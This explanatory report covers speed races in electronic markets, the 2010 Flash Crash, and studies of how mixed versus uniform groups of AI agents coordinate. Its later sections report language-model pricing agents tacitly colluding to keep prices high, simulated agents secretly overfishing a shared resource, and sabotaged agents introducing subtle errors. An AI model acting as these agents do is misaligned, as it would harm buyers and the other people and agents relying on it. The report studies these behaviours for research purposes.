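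The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. A rival's computer, which saw the same price jump, sends a message to buy at £10.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive. If the rival's message arrives first, the trade goes through and the rival makes £20 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a system reacts.

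Such races are hard to study because ordinary market data leave out the losers. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found transactions on a Chicago exchange within microseconds (millionths of a second) of each other. It could not establish whether the traders had been racing, whether they had been reacting to one another, or whether their orders had been waiting in the exchange's systems.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used better data, covering every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, there were 2.2 billion messages. A race appears in the data as one message that succeeds and others that arrive too late.

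Traders raced an average of 537 times a day, about once a minute, to trade the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22% of the value traded in these shares. A typical race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets.

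Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87% of them, because they entered nearly all of them. The six did about 80% of the sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that others sniped, while everyone else posted the remaining 58%. Money therefore flowed from slower firms to faster ones, as one would expect if differences in speed cause harm.

### Why relative speed matters more than average speed

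If every firm halved its reaction time, the same firms would win the same races. Trading firms have come close to doing this. Within about ten years they went from measuring races in thousandths of a second to measuring them in millionths, and the opportunities to profit from speed did not disappear. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes their value as seemingly constant. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) similarly predicts that the return on a faster connection depends partly on how much competitors' delays vary.

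Firms keep paying for microwave links, specialised chips and space next to the exchange, since any firm that stops paying for speed will fall behind. Investors ultimately cover the cost. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the firms' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Average speed has sometimes mattered, though. The same review cites research from 2011 which found that computerised trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more informative. The gains from later increases in speed are more doubtful. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a study by Ye, Yao and Gai, who found that when the Nasdaq exchange became even faster, traders offered fewer shares at the quoted prices.

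Making all traders equally fast would not solve the problem. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, the exchange would still have to put one message first. Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange gave the win to a message that had arrived slightly later.

Some algebra shows what equal speed would and wouldn't change. Suppose N equally fast firms watch a share. One posts offers and the others wait to snipe them. Let L be what the market maker loses if one of the others wins a race, and R what it earns from ordinary investors between races. It fails to cancel in time with probability (N − 1)/N, so on average it makes

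R − L(N − 1)/N

Each of the other firms wins a race with probability 1/N and makes L/N. Firms would switch to whichever role paid better, so both must pay the same, which happens when R = L. A slow market maker would lose every race and make R − L, which is then zero, so it would just break even.

Ordinary investors pay R in both cases, so in this model differences in speed affect which firms collect the money but not how much investors pay. When two agents pass work back and forth, by contrast, the harm disappears if their speeds match. In a race, the harm comes from a rule that rewards whoever is first, however small the lead.

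The model leaves out reasons for market makers to differ, such as how much risk they can bear. It also assumes that slow firms know they will take losses and charge enough to cover them. A slow firm that did not know this would lose money until it learned or left the market.

### How batch auctions remove the advantage

An exchange can change the rule if the rule is the problem. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price.

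Batch auctions help slower traders. Suppose one firm reacts 10 microseconds faster than another. On an ordinary exchange, the faster firm wins every race between them. A batch auction processes orders together at the end of each interval, so if both firms have time to respond to a piece of news, it doesn't matter whose order arrives first. The faster firm gains an advantage only when the news arrives so late that it can respond before the auction but its rival can't. With an interval of a tenth of a second, this happens for about one news event in 10,000.

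The auction also makes snipers compete on price. Suppose the market maker fails to cancel its offer of 1,000 shares at £10.00 when they are worth £10.02. On an ordinary exchange, the first buyer gets them for £10.00. If several firms bid for them in the same auction, each can profit at any price below £10.02, so competition pushes the price close to that and the market maker loses almost nothing.

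Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They divide the profits from races, as a share of all other trading, by the average cost investors pay. The result is an upper limit for any real reform, since it assumes that the new design removes every race and creates no new problems. Traders would also have to wait up to a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to a pension fund but does matter to a firm whose business depends on speed. *Liquid Speed* cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that exchanges may design delays to maximise their own profits, which could leave the race in place.

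The same problem could arise among AI agents wherever the first acceptable order wins. An agent that resells concert tickets might update its prices once a minute. When a band announces its last tour, a faster agent could buy the tickets at the old price before the next update. Giving the seller a faster model would help only until buyers upgraded too. A website could instead collect offers for a minute and sell to the highest bidder, so small differences in speed would no longer matter.

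### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Races transfer small sums between traders, but fast and slow traders can also disrupt a whole market. During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% or more within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

According to the American regulators' report that September, it began with one large sale. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount using a mixture of programs and human judgement.

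Fast trading firms were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, and they soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

This activity probably made trading volume a misleading signal for the selling program. Heavy trading usually means many buyers, so selling more when volume is high is usually cautious. Here, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The more the fast firms traded with one another, the more the program's rule allowed it to sell. Neither policy was unusual by itself, but the combination caused the trouble.

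Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identified the account behind every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before. They found that the most active fast traders kept the same trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

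Differences in speed therefore seem to have amplified the fall rather than started it. The program sold faster than long-term investors could decide to buy, and the fast firms bought in their place for only moments at a time. But the size of the sale and the program's rule of selling regardless of price mattered at least as much. If the program had spread the sale over five hours, the same firms would probably have handled it without much trouble. The cause is also partly in dispute, because American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel, and said this had contributed to the fall.

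Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The pause was short for a human investor but extremely long for the fast firms, and it was enough to interrupt the cycle of selling. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argue that batch auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear sniping will offer to trade more at each price. That is plausible for brief gaps in the market, but batch auctions would have helped less against a program set to sell 75,000 contracts at any price. The obvious remedy for that is a price limit in the program itself.

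## Do mixed groups of AI agents coordinate worse than uniform ones?

In most experiments so far, AI agents built on different models tend to coordinate less well than agents built on the same model, even when both groups are equally capable on average. The difference is greatest when success depends on a convention that the agents can't discuss beforehand. It can almost disappear when agents can exchange messages or when their developers all train them by the same rule. The agents in most of these experiments share a goal, so their failures are miscoordination rather than conflict, unlike in markets where fast traders profit from slow ones.

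### Why two equally able agents can fail together

Researchers compare an agent's self-play and cross-play scores. The self-play score is how well it does with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself. The cross-play score is how well it does with an agent that trained separately. If two agents have the same self-play score but do badly together, lack of ability can't be the reason.

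*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent that trains with itself settles on one of the nine better levers and always scores 1 when playing with itself. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so an agent that trained separately will probably have settled on another. Such a pair matches one time in nine and averages 0.11. Agents trained this way never choose the 0.9 lever, although it is the only one that both could single out without talking.

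A private favourite is worth having only if agents rarely meet strangers. If every agent has one and a share q of meetings are between strangers, the average score is 1 − 8q/9. Once q is above about 11%, all the agents would do better with the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints to give one another about colour or number. Twelve agents trained by the same method, with small differences in their networks and random starting points, averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

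The remedy, called Other-Play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, so a private code based on particular colours stops working. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play score. Adding a second training task, in which agents predicted which cards were playable, raised cross-play to 22.07. Twenty people from a board game club also scored higher with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

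Newer agents can still fail in this way. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly training rewarded agents for keeping their choices random. The table gives average Hanabi scores.

| Players | Low randomness: self-play | Low randomness: cross-play | High randomness: self-play | High randomness: cross-play |
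|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

In two-player games, the two kinds of agent have scores that differ by 0.03 points with their own partners and by 9 points with unfamiliar partners. In four-player games, agents that score almost perfectly with their own partners score almost nothing with unfamiliar ones. Testing each agent only with copies of itself would not reveal this problem.

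Randomness during training probably helps because an agent can't rely on a fragile private code if its partner often does something unexpected. Separately trained agents then tend to settle on the same, more obvious strategy. The researchers remove the randomness after training. This didn't work in another game, Yokai, where agents became compatible only when there was so much randomness that they could hardly learn to play.

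### Three different models in one team

Language models might avoid such clashes, since they learn from much of the same text and can talk to one another. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested this in ALEM, a survival game where three agents explore, gather materials, trade, build and fight. The agents are a warrior, a forager and a miner, each better than the others at certain jobs.

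ALEM gives agents a coordination reward for jobs that need several of them, such as mining the same rock at the same moment or finishing what a teammate has just started, and a separate base reward for the rest of the game. Both scores are percentages of the maximum.

The researchers first tested 13 models in uniform teams, then tested six mixed teams on the hardest setting. They compared each mixed team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with two copies of itself. Both sides of the comparison contain the same models in the same proportions, so average capability is roughly fixed and only the mixing changes.

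| Models in the team | Coordination, average of uniform teams | Coordination, mixed team | Change in base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemma 4 models of different sizes | 7.2 | 5.9 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
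| The same three models, with Gemini as miner | 11.9 | 8.6 | +1.0 |

Coordination fell in all six teams, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or about a third. Base reward rose in five of the six, with an average gain of 1.1 points across all six. Total reward therefore fell by only 0.8 points, so anyone looking only at the total would have seen little wrong with mixing.

Part of the fall could come from unequal skill rather than from any clash between agents. Suppose a job succeeds only if all three agents do their part, which they do independently with probabilities a, b and c. The uniform teams succeed with probabilities a³, b³ and c³, and the mixed team with probability abc. The average of the three cubes is larger than abc whenever the probabilities differ, so the mixed team would do worse than the uniform teams' average even if its members did not clash. Applied to the uniform teams'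 scores, this model predicts an average fall of about 0.9 points, well below 3.3.

The worst result was 5.0, from the team with Gemini as warrior. A weak member can't explain this result either, because the weakest of the team's three models scores 8.8 when teamed with copies of itself. Giving the same models different roles recovered about half of the loss, so the score depends partly on which model has which role.

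The most likely explanation is that the models plan differently. An agent that schedules a joint action three turns ahead needs its teammates to keep to the schedule. Tessera and colleagues found an ordered plan in 69% of Gemini's private notes and 32% of Gemma 4 31B's. Gemini also used 36% of its messages to coordinate timing, compared with 22% for Gemma.

The evidence is still limited. Five of the mixed teams played only ten games each, and the sixth played twenty. If mixing had no effect, all six would do worse by chance about one time in 64, but that figure overstates the evidence because the teams share models, so their results are not independent.

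### Hunting a stag without talking

ALEM's agents could send messages throughout. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested groups with and without messaging. Four agents play three rounds of a stag hunt, each choosing in every round to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing.

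Hunting the stag is the better bet only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will do the same. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to choose the stag. An agent that is only moderately confident in each of its partners should therefore hunt a hare.

Groups of four different models, from the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, never cooperated. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one family, cooperated 52.2% of the time. Madmoun and Lahlou then let each agent broadcast a single non-binding word before choosing, and cooperation rose to 96.7% in the groups of four different models and 100% in the groups of two pairs.

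This is strong evidence that messages help and weaker evidence that mixing hurts. No group consisted of four copies of one model, so we don't know whether a uniform group would have hunted the stag without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou also report that GPT-4o and o1-preview, both OpenAI models, did not cooperate without messages, so caution rather than variety may explain the lack of cooperation. Caution also had the advantage of certainty, since four hare hunters are guaranteed 9 points each over three rounds. The groups of two pairs averaged 17.9 without messages, but their scores varied widely because stag hunters sometimes scored nothing.

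### Guessing a number as a group

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared uniform groups, mixed groups and people in a number game. In each round, between 2 and 17 players each pick a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much.

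The table shows the share of games solved. The uniform column averages the results of single-model groups of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, and the mixed groups combine the same models.

| Players | Feedback | Humans | Uniform groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Direction only | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| 2–3 | Exact error | 98% | 58% | 14% |
| 4–7 | Direction only | 48% | 55% | 60% |
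| 4–7 | Exact error | 64% | 27% | 0% |
| 10–17 | Direction only | 35% | 27% | 20% |
| 10–17 | Exact error | 50% | 12% | 0% |

Mixing made little difference when players learned only the direction of the error. When they learned the exact error, people did better, and mixed groups failed almost completely.

Exact feedback can lead each player to correct the whole error. If the total is 20 too low and two agents both add 20, it becomes 20 too high. If a group changes its total by k times the error, the remaining error is (1 − k) times the old one. Human groups had an average k of about 0.77, so they approached the target gradually. Language-model groups averaged about 1.39 and overshot. Llama groups of 4 to 7 players had a k of about 1.88. At that rate, they would still have 17% of the original error after 14 corrections, and they solved no games with exact feedback.

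Copies of one model tend to divide an error by the same rule, while different models may use rules that are each sensible but don't add up to the right correction. Still, when small mixed groups failed with exact feedback, they finished only about 1.5 away from the target on average. To close a gap of one, one agent has to change its number while the others keep theirs, and language models changed their numbers almost every round. Among people in groups of 10 or more, 19% kept the same number for an entire game, while no language model did.

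These groups needed some agents to react while others waited, and mixing models didn't produce that difference. Maini and colleagues came closer by training one small model to keep its number more often. Groups of copies often did best when the model kept its number some of the time. If two agents each change their numbers with probability q, the chance that exactly one changes is 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half.

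The models in this game date from 2024, and the mixed groups answered without reasoning step by step. Uniform groups of DeepSeek-V3 that did reason solved 98% of the small games with exact feedback, the same share as people. Better models might therefore remove much of the difference, though the newer models in ALEM still coordinated worse when mixed.

### What one faulty agent does to a group

The more agents vary, the more likely it is that one of them is far less reliable than the rest. How much harm that agent does depends largely on who checks its work.

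In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sabotaged one agent in each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages, and they didn't tell the other agents.

Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5% where all the agents talk to one another as equals. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchies, where an agent at the top compares several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. Among types of work, performance fell most on code, by 22.6%, and least on translation, by 4.7%. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems.

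Hierarchies aren't always the safest arrangement. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which examines communication faults, groups of equals lost 37% to 62% of the tasks they could otherwise do, while chains and hierarchies lost about 97%. This is compatible with the earlier ranking that favored hierarchies if they are good at catching wrong answers but fail when information doesn't reach the agent that needs it. Changing the model recovered at most 4.5% of the failed tasks, whereas letting the agents talk as equals recovered 19% to 27%.

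A reckless agent can do more damage when it needs nobody's approval. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) simulates agents that share a resource such as a fishery. Cooperative groups kept the resource stable for all 12 rounds, while uncooperative strategies, such as secretly overfishing, made it collapse within one to seven. As in the unilateralist's curse, the other agents' restraint offers little protection.

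When agents must agree, the rest of the group can outweigh a bad member. A classic result in computer science guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often coped with a larger share of faulty members. The two findings are compatible because the classic result has to hold for the worst possible faults, not just those in a test.

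### Uniform groups can agree on something nobody expected

Agents in a uniform group agree more easily, but what they agree on can be hard to predict. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies populations in which every agent uses the same model. In each round, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole population, yet nearly all populations ended up using one word.

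The word a group settled on was often not the one that individual agents preferred at the start. Groups sometimes amplified a slight preference or developed a strong one when individual agents had none. They could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Population size matters because a few chance matches early on can decide which word a small group settles on. In a large group these accidents average out, so the outcome depends on any consistent bias in how the model responds to its recent rounds. Testing one agent with an empty memory can't reveal that bias. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending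 on the model and the words.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly finds that groups of up to 500 agents are probably at least as prone to such effects as groups of 50. A company that tests its agents one at a time or in tens could therefore miss effects that appear when it deploys thousands.

Mixing models might weaken these effects. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen agents and of Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and of Llama settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. In a population of Qwen and GPT-4o agents, the two biases might cancel out, the larger group might prevail, or the agents might never agree. Flint and colleagues tested only uniform populations. They see mixed ones as a next step, according to Quadir, who wrote about the study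 for City St George's, University of London, when it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They also used a deliberately simple game and measured only a mismatch between individual and group preferences. The choice of word was harmless, but agents could in principle settle on a price or a safety threshold through the same process.

### Do messages or a shared protocol remove the cost of mixing?

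Messages help agents coordinate a lot, but they don't always prevent the loss from mixing different agents. When Tessera and colleagues removed messages from uniform teams in ALEM, coordination fell from 17.5 to 5.3 for Gemini and from 8.8 to 3.8 for Gemma 4 31B. The mixed teams could send messages and still lost about a third of their coordination reward. One word is enough in a stag hunt because the agents have only one thing to agree on, but in ALEM they must repeatedly agree on a target, a place and a time, and then all be there.

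Messages can leave agents worse off when their interests differ. Madmoun and Lahlou also had their four models play a game in which each agent has 20 tokens per round and can put some into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and is shared equally, so an agent gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one it puts in. Agents can also pay to punish one another. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. When the pot grew by a factor of 4, agents got back one token for each one they put in. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and earnings rose too.

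A shared training rule can help agents coordinate without any messages. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of Other-Play with different technical details, as separate companies might, and kept the 11 that produced competent agents. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together in Yokai, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. So developers may not need to share code or models if they agree on the rule. But this result comes from one game, and a single research team wrote all the versions.

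Such a rule helps much less with agents that don't follow it. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a training method that, in its simplest form, prevents agents from forming conventions at all. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.5 with their own partners and 20.4 with strangers trained in the same way, but only 13.1 with a bot that imitated human players. Avoiding conventions also lowered their scores with their own partners, since Other-Play agents scored 24.0 with theirs. The later agents trained by Forkel and colleagues gave up very little of their score with their own partners and did nearly as well with strangers.

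Developers can't easily retrain today's language models together, but they could give them all the same written procedure. In ALEM, for example, every agent could announce a target, a position and a turn number in a fixed format, then wait for its teammates to confirm. Rerunning the six mixed teams with this procedure would show how much of the one-third loss comes from mismatched habits that a shared procedure can fix.

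## When do differences between agents reduce harm?

Differences between agents could reduce harm when the agents do damage by making the same choice. Buyers pay less when sellers don't settle on a high price, and agents that share a few servers get more done when they don't all pick the same one. Differences were harmful in ALEM, where mixing models made teams worse at coordinating on useful work.

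### How patience keeps prices high

Tacit collusion is hard to sustain because each seller can gain by undercutting the others, but fear of the consequences can deter them. In the simplest model, two sellers follow a grim-trigger strategy. Both charge a high price until either cuts it, and then both charge the competitive price forever. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone.

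Suppose a seller earns C per round while both charge the high price, D in the round when it undercuts, and N per round at the competitive price. Its patience is its discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts today on a dollar of profit in the next round. A seller with a δ of 0 cares only about the current round. Charging the high price forever is worth C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The high price is therefore at least as profitable if

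δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of this form and tests its predictions in a simulated market. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.92, each earns about $33.70 per 100 potential customers, compared with about $22.30 at the competitive price of $1.47. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as possible earns about $41.20 for one round. The minimum discount factor is therefore (41.20 − 33.70)/(41.20 − 22.30), or about 0.4.

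Both sellers have to meet this condition, so whether they can collude depends on the less patient one. Two sellers with discount factors of 0.5 can collude, but sellers with 0.2 and 0.8 can't, although their average is the same. Moving two equal discount factors apart without changing their average always makes one seller less patient than before, so in this model it can end collusion but never start it.

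That result assumes that the sellers always split the market equally. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) shows that sellers who differ in patience can collude if and only if their average discount factor exceeds a threshold. They can do this by dividing the market unevenly. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024), the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones. An impatient seller has less reason to cheat if it gets its reward early. If sellers can manage such an arrangement, their ability to collude depends on their average patience, not on how much they differ.

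### Prices set by unlike pairs

Keppo and colleagues had copies of a DeepSeek language model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents one of 0. The agents didn't know how demand depended on price and had to learn it from their own sales. The table gives averages over ten runs, and every seller in it is patient unless labeled otherwise.

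| Sellers | Price above competitive level | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic agents | About 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning program | 2% | Never |
| Language model and adapting Q-learning program | 8% | Never |
| Larger and smaller language model | 21% | 458 |

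Keppo and colleagues take the 10% as evidence that differences in patience disrupt collusion. But the midpoint of the two uniform pairs is 11%, so the mixed pair is roughly where it would be if only average patience mattered. Replacing one patient agent with a myopic one lowered the average price by 18 cents, and a drop to the midpoint between the uniform pairs' prices would have been 16 cents.

The grim-trigger model instead predicts a complete return to the competitive price, because a myopic seller can never meet the condition. But prices can stay somewhat higher even if the myopic seller doesn't cooperate. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65. A myopic seller would then earn the most in that round by charging about $1.55, still above the competitive price of $1.47.

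A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also found no sign that differences in patience protect buyers. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, two myopic agents 29% below it, and a mixed pair 36% above it. Average patience would suggest a price about 14% above the competitive level, the midpoint of the first two results, so the mixed pair charged much more than expected. This result is tentative because the test had only five runs per pair.

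The 7% for unequal data has a similar weakness, because there was no pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices. A seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the minimum discount factor becomes

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

In this market, it rises from about 0.4 when the rival notices every cut to about 0.87 when it notices one cut in ten. Two sellers without data should therefore find it even harder to collude than one with data and one without. The lower price probably comes from the missing information rather than the difference between the agents.

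The results for Q-learning are better evidence that variety reduces harm. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. Earlier research, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pairs of Q-learning programs collude in this kind of market. Pairs of patient language models collude too, so averaging the behavior of the two types can't explain why a language model and a Q-learning program end up close to the competitive price. The language model kept its price steady to invite cooperation, and the program did not respond.

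But the Q-learning programs had trained with programs of the same kind until their preferred prices stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and then had only 1,000 rounds with a new partner. One version couldn't adapt at all, and the other might have learned to collude given more time. The figures for these pairs also use the lower of the two final prices, which makes the pairs look slightly more competitive than an average would.

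A difference in capability did not reduce the harm. The larger model had about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the smaller one had about 14 billion. This pair took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two large models did, but reached nearly the same price. The larger model set a steady price early on, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

### Four companies' models in one market

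Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a better design for separating the effect of variety from that of average capability. Lee compared each mixed market of four sellers with the average of uniform markets built on the same models. The models were the cheapest from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

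The collusion index in the table is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The uniform prices are averages of the figures Lee gives for each model.

| Models in the market | Index, uniform | Index, mixed | Price, uniform | Price, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | $2.10 | $2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | $1.90 | $1.82 |
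| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | $1.71 | $1.56 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | $2.46 | $2.06 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | $2.27 | $1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | $2.07 | $1.55 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | $2.08 | $1.41 |

Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't reduce collusion by itself. Sellers' profits rose in all three pairs that included Gemini, and only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run, the highest average opening price of the four, and stopped cutting its price after about 30 rounds. Partners that also stopped cutting their prices then settled near Gemini's.

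Variety looks better when measured by prices than by profits. Every mixed market had a lower average price than the uniform markets built on the same models. The two measures differ because a price above the monopoly level hurts sellers as well as buyers. Uniform GPT markets drifted to around $3 in 14 of 20 runs, and uniform Gemini markets got stuck at exactly $3.00 in four. These runs score as weak collusion on the index, even though buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged. Pairing a model with a different one usually brought the price back down.

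This is probably the best evidence that variety among sellers can protect buyers, but two of the price differences are only 2 and 8 cents, and results varied widely between runs of the same market. In a few runs with GPT, prices also fell below cost, which real sellers couldn't afford for long.

Using different models did not reduce collusion in a market where two sellers chose how much of two products to make. *Institutional AI* (2026) scores collusion in this market from 0 to 4. Pairs of the same model averaged about 3.0, and pairs of models from different companies averaged about 3.2. The sellers colluded by each specialising in one product, so they had to make different choices, and using different models was no obstacle to that.

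Evidence from real markets is mixed too. Lee summarises research finding that margins at German petrol stations in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. But Lee also cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if a faster rival can match it almost immediately. Differences in speed can therefore hurt buyers even where using different pricing methods helps them.

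### When agents need to choose differently

Agents do well by making the same choice in a coordination game and different choices in an anti-coordination game. Suppose two agents must exchange a file and each picks a format without asking the other. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff, then the second agent's.

| | Second agent picks format A | Second agent picks format B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks format A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
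| **First agent picks format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose each agent has a job to run, and a server can handle only one job at a time.

| | Second agent picks server A | Second agent picks server B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks server A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **First agent picks server B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two copies of a model that always picks A get the best result in the first game and the worst in the second. More generally, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the chances that two different models pick option i. Two copies of the first model match with probability Σpᵢ², two copies of the second with probability Σqᵢ², and one of each with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. The average for the two uniform pairs exceeds the figure for the mixed pair by

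(Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ²)/2 − Σpᵢqᵢ = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²/2

The right-hand side can't be negative, so mixed pairs are never more likely to match than uniform pairs are on average. If the models behave the same way in both games, mixing them worsens results in the coordination game by exactly as much as it improves them in the anti-coordination game.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and about 300 people to name a city, a colour and ten other kinds of thing. Some had no reason to match anyone, some were rewarded for matching a partner, and some for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

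| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for either | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Pairing different models reduced successful matches by 20 percentage points and unwanted matches by 19. The two reductions are nearly equal partly by luck, since the models changed their answers when the reward changed, but the similarity fits the formula well.

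The copies clashed even though they understood the task. When they had to differ, the models' written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched its own copy 93% of the time in this condition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 12% of the time.

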